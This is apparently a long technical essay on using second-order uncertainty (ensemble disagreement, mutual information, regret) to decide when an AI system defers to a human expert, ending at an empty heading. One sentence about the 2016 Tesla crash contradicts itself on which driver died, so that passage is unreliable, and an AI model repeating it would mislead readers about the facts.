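# Uncertainty about uncertainty as a trigger for AI deferral

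## Deferral, and what it means to be uncertain about one's uncertainty

An AI system defers when it hands a decision to a human expert, a mentor who supervises it, or a stronger model. Deferral lets the system work alone on the cases it handles well and send the rest to a party better placed to decide them. The system usually chooses which cases to send based on how uncertain its prediction is. Researchers are increasingly studying whether that choice should also depend on how reliable the uncertainty estimate is.

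Abstention is closely related to deferral, but a system that abstains declines to answer without passing the case to a particular person or model. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes the two, and also distinguishes deferring to another model from deferring to a person. Engineers can train a second model or pick one from a pool of models with different strengths, but they have to take a human expert's abilities as given. The expert costs money whether or not her answer is right, and she may have information that the model never receives, such as the result of a further medical test.

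### The threshold rule

Abstention and deferral usually run on the same mechanism. The system computes an uncertainty score for each input and gives up the case when the score exceeds a limit. (With a confidence score the direction flips, and the system gives up the case when the score is too low.)

Where to set the limit depends on the operator's staffing and tolerance for errors. An operator with enough staff to review a tenth of all cases can run the system on held-out examples, sort the scores, and put the limit where the most uncertain tenth begins. An operator with a maximum error rate can choose the limit that lets the system answer as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate on those cases below the maximum. An older formulation, which Ruggieri and Pugnana trace to work by Chow in 1970, assigns a penalty to not answering. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for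 abstaining, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 0.3. When the system can defer to a human expert, the natural score compares how likely the expert is to be right with how likely the model is.

### Scores that need only one prediction

Take a model that has to answer yes or no and gives "yes" a probability *p*. The simplest confidence score is the top-class probability, the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Entropy is a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. For two outcomes it is

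H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

which comes to 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. Label variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is the variance of the outcome itself when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0.

With two classes, each of these measures depends only on how far *p* is from one half, so they all rank the inputs in the same order and the choice among them makes no difference to a threshold rule. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same top-class probability, but their entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits.

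A principled way to choose a measure of uncertainty is to start from the decision-maker's loss function, which determines the measure. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) defines uncertainty as the loss she expects when she acts as well as her beliefs allow. Under squared error, that expected loss is the variance. Under logarithmic loss, which is greater the less probability she gave to what actually happened, it is the entropy.

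Every score so far measures first-order uncertainty, the uncertainty that a single predictive distribution expresses. Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty about which predictive distribution is right. The paper *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library of the same name, defines the distinction formally. A first-order predictor maps an input to a probability distribution over outcomes, while a second-order predictor maps it to a distribution over such distributions, or to a set of them.

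### Two cases with the same average

Many systems run several models, called an ensemble, on the same input and average their probabilities. If every model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6, the average is 0.6. The average is also 0.6 if half of the models assign it 1.0 and the other half assign it 0.2.

| Quantity | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability of the average | 0.6 | 0.6 |
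| Predictive entropy (entropy of the average) | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Label variance of the average | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average entropy of the individual models | 0.971 bits | 0.361 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.610 bits |
| Average label variance of the individual models | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble variance | 0 | 0.16 |

The top three rows are identical, so no rule that depends only on the averaged prediction can treat the cases differently. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) make the same point with coins in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A coin known to be fair and a coin about which one has no information both get a probability of one half for heads.

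What recovers the difference is a formula that splits the predictive entropy in two:

predictive entropy = average member entropy + mutual information.

In case B, the models that give 1.0 have zero entropy, and the models that give 0.2 have an entropy of 0.722 bits each. The average is 0.361 bits, and subtracting that from 0.971 leaves 0.610 bits. In case A, each model has an entropy of 0.971 bits, so the difference is zero.

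Mutual information is how much the outcome would reveal about which model is right. Suppose that one of the two camps in case B is right and that each is equally likely to be. One bit of information is then missing about which camp it is. If the outcome is "no", which has a probability of 0.4, the models that gave 1.0 are wrong and no uncertainty remains. If it is "yes", the odds move to five to one in favour of those models, which leaves 0.65 bits unresolved. On average 0.39 bits remain, so the outcome supplies 0.61. In case A the outcome favours no model over another.

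Variance splits the same way. The total label variance is the average of the individual models' label variances plus the ensemble variance, which is the variance of the models' predicted probabilities. In case B, each prediction is 0.4 away from the mean, so the ensemble variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The remaining 0.08 comes from the label variance of the models that predicted 0.2.

"Variance" can mean two things here. Label variance is a first-order measure and cannot distinguish case A from case B. Ensemble variance can distinguish them, so it is a second-order measure, though a simple one. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) defines epistemic uncertainty as ensemble variance.

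Ensemble variance and mutual information usually rise together, but they are not interchangeable. If half the models give 0.4 and half give 0.6, the ensemble variance is 0.01 and the mutual information is about 0.03 bits. If half give 0 and half give 0.2, the variance is the same, but the mutual information is about 0.11 bits, because mutual information gives more weight to disagreement near 0 or 1. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report a related weakness from earlier work: mutual information stays low when the models give vague but different predictions, even if, like the 0.4 and 0.6 models, they recommend opposite answers.

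### Randomness and ignorance

In the usual reading of the entropy formula, average member entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain even if the true probabilities were known. Mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary would settle only the second. They add that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent who must decide at once, but it can matter to one who is able to refuse or wait.

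The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when the model sees one feature of each input but separate cleanly when it sees two, so the second feature removes uncertainty that had looked irreducible. This matters in practice for deferral, because a doctor who can order another test can add a feature. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly call the split a modelling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data.

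Bickford Smith and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities and then treated them as one. People often want an epistemic measure to tell them how much predictive entropy would fall after unlimited further data. Mutual information only estimates that fall, and the estimate can be bad.

A more concrete reading uses regret, the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, which uses the true probabilities. Suppose again that in case B the true probability is equally likely to be 1.0 or 0.2. A system that forecasts 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24. A predictor using the true probability would have an expected squared error of 0 in the first situation and 0.16 in the second, or 0.08 on average. The difference is 0.16, which equals the ensemble variance. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám,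 Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, for a model that averages over its possible parameters by Bayes' rule, variance is the expected regret under squared loss and mutual information is the expected regret under logarithmic loss.

This calculation of expected regret assumes that the models in the ensemble cover the real possibilities. Models trained in the same way can share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If all the models in case A share one mistake and the true probability is 0.1, the regret under squared loss is (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25, even though the ensemble variance is still zero.

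### Where the phrase comes from

Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the expression "uncertainty on uncertainty" from *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), which uses it for epistemic uncertainty while discussing a fatal car crash. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged struck a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. Varshney and Alemzadeh attribute the failure to brake to rare circumstances, with a high, white truck across the road under a bright sky.

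The car's driver died and the truck driver was unhurt, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, but their account says the truck driver died. Human error also played a larger part in the probable cause than the machine-learning retelling suggests. The truck driver failed to yield, and the car's driver had stopped paying attention because he relied too much on the automation, whose design permitted it. The crash is therefore an awkward example to use in arguing for better uncertainty estimates, because any signal to hand over control would have had to reach a driver who was no longer watching the road.

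The phrase is older than the crash. Varshney and Alemzadeh cite a January 2016 Stanford technical report by Duchi, Glynn and Johari titled "Uncertainty on uncertainty, robustness, and simulation".

A classifier's confidence is typically lowest near the boundary between two classes. This makes sense where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary runs through the region where the classes overlap. Where there are few or no examples, the boundary's position depends on the model's built-in assumptions, and distance from it means very little. An input far from the boundary can then get a confident prediction that no data supports. For inputs in such regions, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend dropping low confidence as the trigger for deferral and always sending rare combinations of features to a person. They had encountered this problem at IBM, in a model that predicted which employees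 would resign. One employee, in Australia, had gone 17 years without a promotion, and the data included nobody similar. Such rare cases went to manual inspection.

### How to tell a good score from a bad one

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, "yes" should be correct for 60 percent of the inputs where the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. The standard summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between each bin's mean prediction and observed frequency, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

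Calibration is measured over groups of inputs, so it can miss differences within a group. Suppose 200 inputs have a mean prediction of 0.6, half of them like case A and half like case B, and "yes" is correct for 70 of the A inputs and 50 of the B inputs. The model passes because the overall rate is 60 percent, but anyone who could see the spread would forecast 0.7 for the A inputs and 0.5 for the B inputs. Hoarau's stricter standard, epistemic calibration, requires the frequency to match the mean separately for each pattern of spread. If a model meets this standard, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides.

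A deferral rule needs a score that orders inputs well. The standard test is selective prediction, in which the system answers only the inputs with the lowest uncertainty scores and the evaluator measures accuracy on those. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 inputs right. If the evaluator discards the 20 inputs with the highest scores, and 15 of them are errors, the model is right on 75 of the remaining 80, or about 94 percent. Repeating this for every rejection rate produces the accuracy-rejection curve. The curve should rise as more inputs are rejected, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) notes that it would stay nearly flat with random scores. The area under the curve, called the accuracy-rejection area, summarizes it in one number, and higher is better.

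That number depends on both the model's accuracy and the quality of its score, so an accurate model with a useless score can beat a weak model with an excellent one. Paplhám and colleagues correct for this with a related curve that plots average loss. They rescale its area so that 0 corresponds to the best possible ordering of a model's own predictions and 1 to a random ordering.

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether a score distinguishes inputs unlike the training data from familiar ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers often treat the result as a measure of how well the score captures epistemic uncertainty, partly because they cannot compute regret from ordinary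 datasets, which have only one label per input.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a loose substitute for detecting inputs the model will get wrong. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ideal detector depends only on how common an input is in the unfamiliar data relative to the familiar data, not on whether the model gets it wrong. Flagging a photograph in an odd style therefore counts as a correct detection even if the model classifies it correctly and referring it to a doctor is unnecessary. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still reports AUROC, but it also reports the objection that an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty concerns an input's label, not where the input came from.

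### Two comparisons and four kinds of signal

Ensemble variance is already a second-order signal, so whether second-order uncertainty should trigger deferral is really two questions. The first is whether second-order signals are better than predictive entropy or top-class probability for choosing which cases to hand over. The second is whether more elaborate second-order signals are better than ensemble variance. An experiment in which a sophisticated method beats entropy answers only the first question, because a simple variance calculation over a few models might have worked as well.

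The signals fall into four families. Ensemble methods measure how much several models disagree about the same input. Evidential methods train a single network to output a distribution over class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution, so they don't need several models. Credal methods output a credal set, a convex set of probability distributions that all count as possible, so in case B the answer would be "anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0". Instability methods ask a system the same question repeatedly, sometimes in different words, and measure how much its confidence changes.

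## When the spread behind a probability should change the decision

*Higher Order Probabilities* (Kyburg, 2013), a paper from a 1987 workshop, gives a short argument that the spread behind a probability should never change a decision. Suppose a system is unsure which of several probability distributions is right and gives each one a weight. It can find the expected loss of an action by computing the loss under each distribution and taking the weighted average, or by averaging the distributions first and computing the loss once. Both methods add up the same terms in a different order, so they give the same number, and anything the average leaves out, including the spread, doesn't affect the choice.

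In case A, every model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, while in case B the models split evenly between 1.0 and 0.2. Under 0/1 loss, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. Answering "yes" in case A therefore has an expected loss of 0.4. In case B, the expected loss is 0 if the models at 1.0 are right and 0.8 if the models at 0.2 are right, which also averages 0.4.

Kyburg also explains why the system has to act on the average. If it acted on any other number, a clever opponent could offer it bets that exploit the mismatch. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl (2013) approaches the same point from an observer's perspective, arguing that nobody can tell from a rational agent's bet on a single event whether the agent has a spread of probabilities in mind or only one.

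### Chow's rule and its premises

Chow's rule, introduced earlier, applies the same reasoning when deferral carries a fixed penalty. The system defers if the expected loss of its best answer is higher than that penalty. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplhám (2025) distinguish two versions of the rule. The classical version assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities, so the expected loss reflects only randomness in the outcome. In the second version, the system has learned from limited data and has to use its averaged prediction instead. Its expected loss, which Franc and Paplhám call total uncertainty, then includes ignorance as well as randomness.

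Under logarithmic loss, total uncertainty is the predictive entropy. Under 0/1 loss, it is 1 minus the top-class probability of the average prediction, which is 0.4 in both of our cases. Any fixed loss for deferring therefore leads to the same decision in both cases. For example, the system should defer if that loss is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5.

The argument is valid, but it needs four premises:

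1. The model is epistemically calibrated, so its average matches the observed frequency whatever the spread.
2. Deferring costs the same for every input.
3. The system decides once, with the information it already has.
4. The decision-maker wants the lowest expected loss.

### When the average is wrong

Hoarau proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the spread in an epistemically calibrated model adds nothing to what the mean reveals about the outcome. Inputs that share a mean and a variance may come from several patterns of spread, but within each pattern the frequency of "yes" equals the mean, so it equals the mean in the whole group too. Knowing the variance therefore doesn't change the probability of "yes". This is close to restating the definition, but it gives engineers something to check, namely whether inputs with the same mean and different spreads turn out differently.

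Hoarau also shows how to measure a failure. The average squared distance between the models' predictions and the observed frequency always equals the ensemble variance plus the squared error of the mean prediction. In the earlier example, "yes" was correct for 50 of the 100 inputs that resembled case B. The predictions of 1.0 and 0.2 for those inputs are 0.5 and 0.3 away from the observed frequency of 0.5, so the average squared distance is 0.17. The ensemble variance accounts for 0.16 of this, and the other 0.01 is the squared error of the mean prediction, which was 0.1 too high.

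In that situation, using the spread can improve decisions. Suppose each error counts as a loss of 1 and each deferral as a loss of 0.45. A system that uses only the average calculates an expected loss of 0.4 for every input, so it answers "yes" to all 200 and makes 80 errors. A system that defers the case B inputs makes 30 errors on the rest and loses 45 from the deferrals, for a total loss of 75.

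A defender of Chow's rule can reasonably reply that the system could use the spread to correct its forecasts to 0.7 and 0.5, apply Chow's rule to the corrected numbers, and make exactly the same decisions. On this view, the spread is one more piece of evidence about the outcome. The statistician Leonard Savage gave it a similarly modest role. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he grants that people feel more "sure" of some probabilities, such as those for dice, than of others. According to Kyburg, Savage thought this feeling was useful only for deciding which probabilities to revise when a person's beliefs turn out to be inconsistent.

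The correction needs labelled examples with the same pattern of spread, and there may be none for rare inputs. An engineer also can't assume that a model needs no correction. In Hoarau's tests, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense on simulated data that suited its assumptions, but poorly calibrated on photographs.

### When the expert knows more

Most experts make mistakes, and make more of them on some cases than on others, so a fixed cost describes them poorly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of large language model agents, gives a more general rule that the model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking.

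Suppose an expert knows the true probability in each case but not the outcome, and charges 0.1. In case A, if the models are right, she would also answer "yes" and be wrong as often as the system. In case B, she would know which camp is right. If it is the 1.0 camp, she would answer "yes" and never be wrong. If it is the 0.2 camp, she would answer "no" and be wrong 20 percent of the time. Her expected loss is therefore 0.1, and the system's regret, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds hers, is 0.3.

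| Under 0/1 loss | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| System's expected loss (total uncertainty) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Informed expert's expected loss (aleatoric part) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Regret (epistemic part) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Expert's expected loss plus her fee of 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Best choice with this expert | Answer | Defer |
| Best choice with a fixed deferral cost of 0.3 | Defer | Defer |

The spread matters here because the expert can remove the system's ignorance but not the randomness. If she could find out the outcome itself, for instance with a biopsy that settles the diagnosis, she would never be wrong in either case. Deferral would again carry a fixed loss, and Chow's rule would apply.

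Franc and Paplhám derive a general rule for this situation, which they call the epistemic reject option. They change what the system tries to minimize. An answer now costs its loss minus the loss of a predictor who knows the true probabilities, and abstaining costs a fixed amount δ. If the system answers a given input with probability *s*, its expected cost is

*s* × expected regret + (1 − *s*) × δ.

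This is a straight line in *s*, so its lowest point is at one end. The system should always answer when the expected regret is at most δ and always abstain when it is greater. When it answers, it should give the same answer as before, because its answer doesn't affect the informed predictor's loss.

Franc and Paplhám write about abstention and don't say who decides after the system abstains, but their rule is also the right one for deferring to a fully informed expert whose fee is δ. Adding the expert's loss to both options shows why. The total for answering becomes the system's own loss, and the total for deferring becomes the expert's loss plus her fee.

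In one of their examples, the two rules lead to different decisions at the same input. A system fits a straight line to data whose noise grows from left to right, with most of the training inputs near zero. The loss is the squared error, and under Chow's rule the system abstains when its expected loss exceeds 2. At an input of zero, the variance of the noise alone is 2.66, so it abstains there however much data it has. Under the epistemic rule, the system eventually answers at that input, because the regret there shrinks toward zero as data accumulate. It abstains far from the training data, where the position of the line is very uncertain.

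Under 0/1 loss, the expected regret is the average of the models' top-class probabilities minus the top-class probability of their average. In case B that is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Ensemble variance can mislead as a trigger for deferral, because resolving disagreement is useful only if it could change the answer. If half of the models give "yes" 1.0 and half give it 0.6, the variance is 0.04 but the regret is zero, since an informed expert would say "yes" either way. If half give 0.6 and half give 0.4, the variance is only 0.01 but the regret is 0.1. Mutual information also ranks the first example above the second, which is the wrong order for a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy.

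The calculation also assumes that the models' spread matches how the true probabilities vary, which epistemic calibration cannot guarantee. Suppose 100 inputs have the spread of case B and 60 of them turn out to be "yes", so the model passes Hoarau's test. Perhaps 50 were certain to be "yes" and the other 50 each had a 0.2 chance, as the models suggest, or perhaps all 100 had a 0.6 chance. One label per input is not enough to distinguish these situations, but an informed expert would make about 10 errors in the first and about 40 in the second, where her fee would be wasted.

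### Weighing randomness against ignorance

A system that decides whether to defer based only on regret will always answer a question about a fair coin toss. Nobody could do better than guess, so its regret is zero, even though it is wrong half the time. This policy is reasonable if somebody has to answer, but bad if the operator can leave the question open or take a safe default action.

Paplhám and colleagues combine the two concerns by giving the system two budgets, one for its average loss and one for its average regret on the cases it answers. They then ask which rule answers the most cases while staying within both. Their unified selector theorem gives the solution. The system should answer when

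(1 − λ) × aleatoric uncertainty + λ × epistemic uncertainty ≤ τ,

where epistemic uncertainty means regret, τ is a threshold, and λ lies between 1/2 and 1.

The weights come from a standard method for optimizing under constraints, which puts a price on whatever is scarce. Let *a* be the price of a unit of loss and *b* the price of a unit of regret, both just high enough to keep the system within its budgets. Answering one more case is worth 1. Since the loss is the aleatoric part plus the regret, the answer costs

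*a* × aleatoric + (*a* + *b*) × regret.

The system should answer when this is less than 1. Dividing by 2*a* + *b* makes the two weights add up to one and gives λ = (*a* + *b*) / (2*a* + *b*). Regret uses up both budgets and randomness uses up only one, so regret never gets the smaller weight. (The full proof needs a further step, because the budgets apply to averages over the answered cases and not to totals.)

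If only the loss budget binds, *b* is zero and λ is 1/2. Randomness and regret then count equally, their sum is total uncertainty, and the rule is Chow's. If only the regret budget binds, *a* is zero and λ is 1, which gives the epistemic reject option. If *a* and *b* are equal, λ is 2/3. As λ goes from 1/2 to 2/3 to 1, case A's score falls from 0.20 to 0.13 to 0, and case B's rises from 0.20 to 0.23 to 0.30. The cases tie when λ is 1/2, and at any higher λ the system hands over case B before case A.

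The same weights appear if the expert can remove some of the randomness. If an extra test lets her halve the aleatoric loss, deferral is worthwhile when half of the aleatoric uncertainty plus all of the regret exceeds her fee, which corresponds to a λ of 2/3. λ is 1 if she can remove none of the randomness and 1/2 if she can remove all of it. This may be the easier way to choose λ for deferral, since a hospital is more likely to know what its specialists can find out than to have a budget for regret.

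The theorem concerns the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true regret, but a real system can only estimate them. It also assumes the combined score varies continuously across inputs. Paplhám and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail under 0/1 loss, where the regret is exactly zero whenever the system gives the best possible answer. Many inputs can then tie at the threshold, and the best rule may answer a random fraction of them.

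### When information is for sale

Pearl borrows a medical example from Spiegelhalter that challenges the assumption that the system decides only once. A patient arrives at a specialist clinic with a 10 percent chance of stomach cancer, based only on how common the disease is among patients referred there. The doctor may be unwilling to act on that figure. If the estimate is still 10 percent after she has asked many questions, she may reasonably order an endoscopy, because no further question would change it much.

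Pearl uses such examples to explain that a person is unsure of a probability to the extent that facts she does not yet know would change her estimate. In another of his examples, a football team's chance of winning depends on whether its star player is suspended, whether the field is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. The chance ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, with a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.078. For someone who learns that the star will play and that the field will probably be wet, the mean rises to 0.556 and the standard deviation falls to 0.063. An ordinary model of the match already contains all this information. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) attributes to Pearl and Kyburg the view that higher-order probabilities exist but derive entirely from the original model.

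Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer any questions. The 10 percent estimate will no longer change, but nobody would trust it more for that reason. He concludes that confidence depends on the range of possibilities, not on whether anyone can investigate them. But the spread gives the doctor a reason to wait only if an available question or test would narrow it.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* measures the benefit of new data, such as the result of an investigation, by the expected fall in the loss of the best action. Suppose that in case B a test points to the right camp 80 percent of the time. If it points to the 1.0 camp, the probability of "yes" rises to 0.84, and the system answers "yes" and is wrong 16 percent of the time. If it points to the 0.2 camp, the probability falls to 0.36, and the system answers "no" and is wrong 36 percent of the time. The average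 loss falls from 0.4 to 0.26, so the test is worth 0.14.

A test that is right only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because the probability of "yes" would be 0.68 or 0.52 afterwards, and the system would answer "yes" either way. Any information about which camp is right could be worth at most 0.3, the regret.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that can ask its user a question and then carry on by itself. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, it should ask only when the expected gain in information outweighs the burden of the interaction. The best question may not be about what the agent is most unsure of, because that may have little effect on what it does next. The agent also has to consult a source that has the answer, since searching documents will not reveal what a user meant by a vague request, and users may not know the facts an agent is missing.

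### When the worst case matters more than the average

Suppose a system faces 100 inputs with the spread of case B, and the same camp is right about all of them. If the system answers "yes" every time, it will make either no errors or about 80. With 100 independent inputs like case A, it will make about 40 errors. The expected number of errors is 40 in both cases, but an operator who could survive 50 errors but not 80 has good reason to treat the two cases differently.

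She can do so and still minimize expected loss if she chooses a loss function that rises steeply with the total number of errors, but she can then no longer score each case separately. A more radical alternative is minimax, which chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Suppose deferring has a loss of 0.5. Under Chow's rule, the system answers in both cases. Under minimax, it still answers in case A, where the expected loss is 0.4 whichever model is right, but it defers in case B, where the expected loss could be as high as 0.8 for "yes" and 1.0 for "no".

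Minimax ignores the weights on the models, so a single outlying model can trigger deferral. If 99 models give "yes" a probability of 1.0 and one gives it 0.2, the average chance of error is below 1 percent, but the worst case is 0.8, so the system still defers. Credal methods have to deal with this problem because they keep a range of probabilities without weights.

### Why stop at the second level?

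If uncertainty about a probability can matter, uncertainty about that uncertainty might matter too, and so on forever. Hume raised this worry in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that our faculty of judgement can err, so a careful reasoner should allow for the chance that any judgement of probability is wrong. Her estimate of that chance could also be wrong, so she should doubt it too. Hume thought that each doubt must weaken the original belief until nothing remains of it.

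The weakening does not follow, because a doubt can raise a probability as easily as lower it. The disagreement in case B, for example, leaves the average at 0.6. In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, Millican raises an objection he considers more fundamental, that reason never obliges anyone to start the series.

*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) extends the worry to second-order probabilities. It argues that the weights on the distributions are no more robust than the distributions themselves, and that a small error in either can change a decision. In Case B, for example, the informed expert is worth 0.3 if the two camps get equal weight. If the weight on the 1.0 camp should have been more than five-sixths, she is worth less than her fee of 0.1.

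One way to stop the series is to treat the two levels as different kinds of probability. *Measuring Uncertainty* (2009) treats the first as objective chance and the second as a person's degree of belief about that chance, so the step from one to the other does not repeat. This fits the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Savage saw no need for two kinds of probability, and credited Bruno de Finetti with analysing a coin of unknown bias in terms of personal belief alone. Kyburg allows for two kinds but denies that they affect his argument. Someone betting on the tenth roll of a loaded die cares about that roll, not the long-run frequency, so she still has to average over the ways the die might be loaded.

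The regret calculation suggests a more practical place to stop. Suppose the system is unsure of its weights in case B. They are equally likely to be 0.7 on the 1.0 camp and 0.3 on the other, or the reverse. On average the weights are still equal, so the system's expected loss is still 0.4 and the informed expert's is still 0.1. The third level does not affect the decision unless somebody can supply information about it, for the same reason that the second level did not affect Kyburg's. An adviser who knew only the right weights would reduce the system's expected loss to 0.34, so her advice is worth 0.06, and at a fee of 0.1 the system should not ask.

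## Disagreement between models, and how it changes over time

In Cases A and B, the models' predictions were given. In practice, an engineer has to build several models that are all reasonable but not identical, and what their disagreement means depends on how she builds them.

The standard method is the deep ensemble, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes as several networks trained from scratch, each from a different random starting point. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on small random batches of examples. A large network can fit the same examples with many different weight settings, and the starting point and the order of the batches determine which one it reaches. To fit well, these settings must all make similar predictions where training data are dense, but they can differ where data are sparse. Engineers therefore treat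 disagreement as a sign of too little relevant training data.

Training ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout requires less because it trains a single network and switches off a random subset of its units each time it makes a prediction, so each prediction comes from a slightly different network. Large language models take too much computation to train repeatedly, so researchers usually run one model several times with different instructions or combine a few existing models.

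A system can use an ensemble without using the disagreement between its members. The deep-ensemble baseline in Rabanser's experiments averages the members' probabilities and uses the highest class probability in that average as its score. This first-order score would treat cases A and B alike. When a deep ensemble beats a single network in such a test, the reason may be that its averaged probabilities are better.

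### What a vote count leaves out

Language models on a panel often return only an answer, without probabilities. The simplest measures of their disagreement are the vote share of the most popular answer and the entropy of the votes. A vote puts all its probability on one answer, so each member's own entropy is zero, and the vote entropy equals both the predictive entropy and the mutual information. For a panel of voters, then, "entropy" and "disagreement" are the same number, and a better score has to use something that the votes don't record. (Five votes sampled from one model with one prompt all come from a single predictive distribution, so their entropy estimates first-order uncertainty.)

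Votes are also a coarse measure of disagreement. Five voters choosing between two answers can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, and every 3–2 split gets the same score, whether the minority has found a fact the others missed or has misread the question.

*DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) tries to tell such splits apart. Five copies of the language model Qwen3.5-27B answer each question under different instructions, such as to act as a devil's advocate or a systematic verifier. If they disagree, the same model reads all five explanations and rates how much evidence the two sides share, whether the minority adds anything new, how strong the minority's argument is, how confident the majority sounds, how complex the reasoning is, and how early the arguments diverge. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these ratings and the vote share into an estimated probability that the majority is right,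 using weights learned from labelled questions.

Jiang tested the method, DiscoUQ, on 2,750 questions from four benchmarks. AUROC here is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

| AUROC | Vote share | DiscoUQ | One model call that reads all five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.670 |
| MMLU | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.798 | 0.867 | 0.805 |
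| ARC-Challenge | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.868 |
| Average | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.791 |

On average, DiscoUQ beat vote share by 0.032 and vote entropy by 0.033, with vote entropy scoring 0.769. It lost to both on ARC-Challenge, where the panel answered 96 percent of 500 questions correctly, leaving only about 20 errors to learn from. Its average lead in accuracy-rejection area was smaller, about 0.01.

The difference is larger for an operator with a fixed accuracy target. On MMLU, a system using DiscoUQ could answer 65.6 percent of the questions while staying 95 percent accurate, compared with 40.4 percent for vote share. But the single call in the last column could answer 91.2 percent, because it can overrule the majority. If a system can make another model call, asking for a fresh decision may be more useful than asking for a description of the disagreement.

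DiscoUQ's probabilities were also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.036 against 0.084 for vote share. The regression probably explains most of this improvement. A second version replaces the ratings with distances between numerical representations of the explanations. Its AUROC was 0.773, barely above that of vote share, but its calibration error was still only 0.040.

Content moderation raises a different problem, because people may disagree about whether a post should stay up even when they understand it in the same way. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. The method converts each explanation *rᵢ* into a vector and averages the similarity over all pairs of the *N*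 agents:

*S* = 2 / (*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ sim(*rᵢ*, *rⱼ*), summed over pairs *i* < *j*.

The panel counts as agreeing if at least four of the five verdicts match, and the explanations count as similar if *S* is at least 0.72, a threshold chosen on separate posts. These two tests sort posts into four groups. Wawer and Chudziak are most interested in "convergent disagreement", where the reasons are similar but the verdicts differ. In one such post, a writer complained that an unnamed group was destroying what "we" had built. The agents noticed the same degrading language and political context, but the harm-focused agent wanted the post removed and the free-expression agent wanted it kept.

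The test was to find the quarter of 1,000 posts from a hate-speech dataset on which human annotators disagreed most. The four-group method had an AUROC of 0.72, beating vote entropy by 0.06 and explanation similarity alone by 0.04. Vote entropy gave 762 of the posts the same score because the panel split 3–2 on each of them. A rule that escalated every split would have sent three-quarters of the posts to reviewers, whereas only 127 posts showed convergent disagreement. The gain depended on the agents having different priorities. When all five had the same prompt, the method did slightly worse than similarity alone.

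Annotator disagreement differs from model error, so these figures don't show that escalation would make decisions more accurate. If informed people disagree about a post, a single reviewer has no correct answer to supply. Wawer and Chudziak argue for sending it to the reviewer anyway, because somebody has to choose which values take priority and that should be a person. They concede that annotators may have disagreed because context was missing or some of them were careless, and that their method cannot tell these causes apart.

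### Predictions that keep flipping during training

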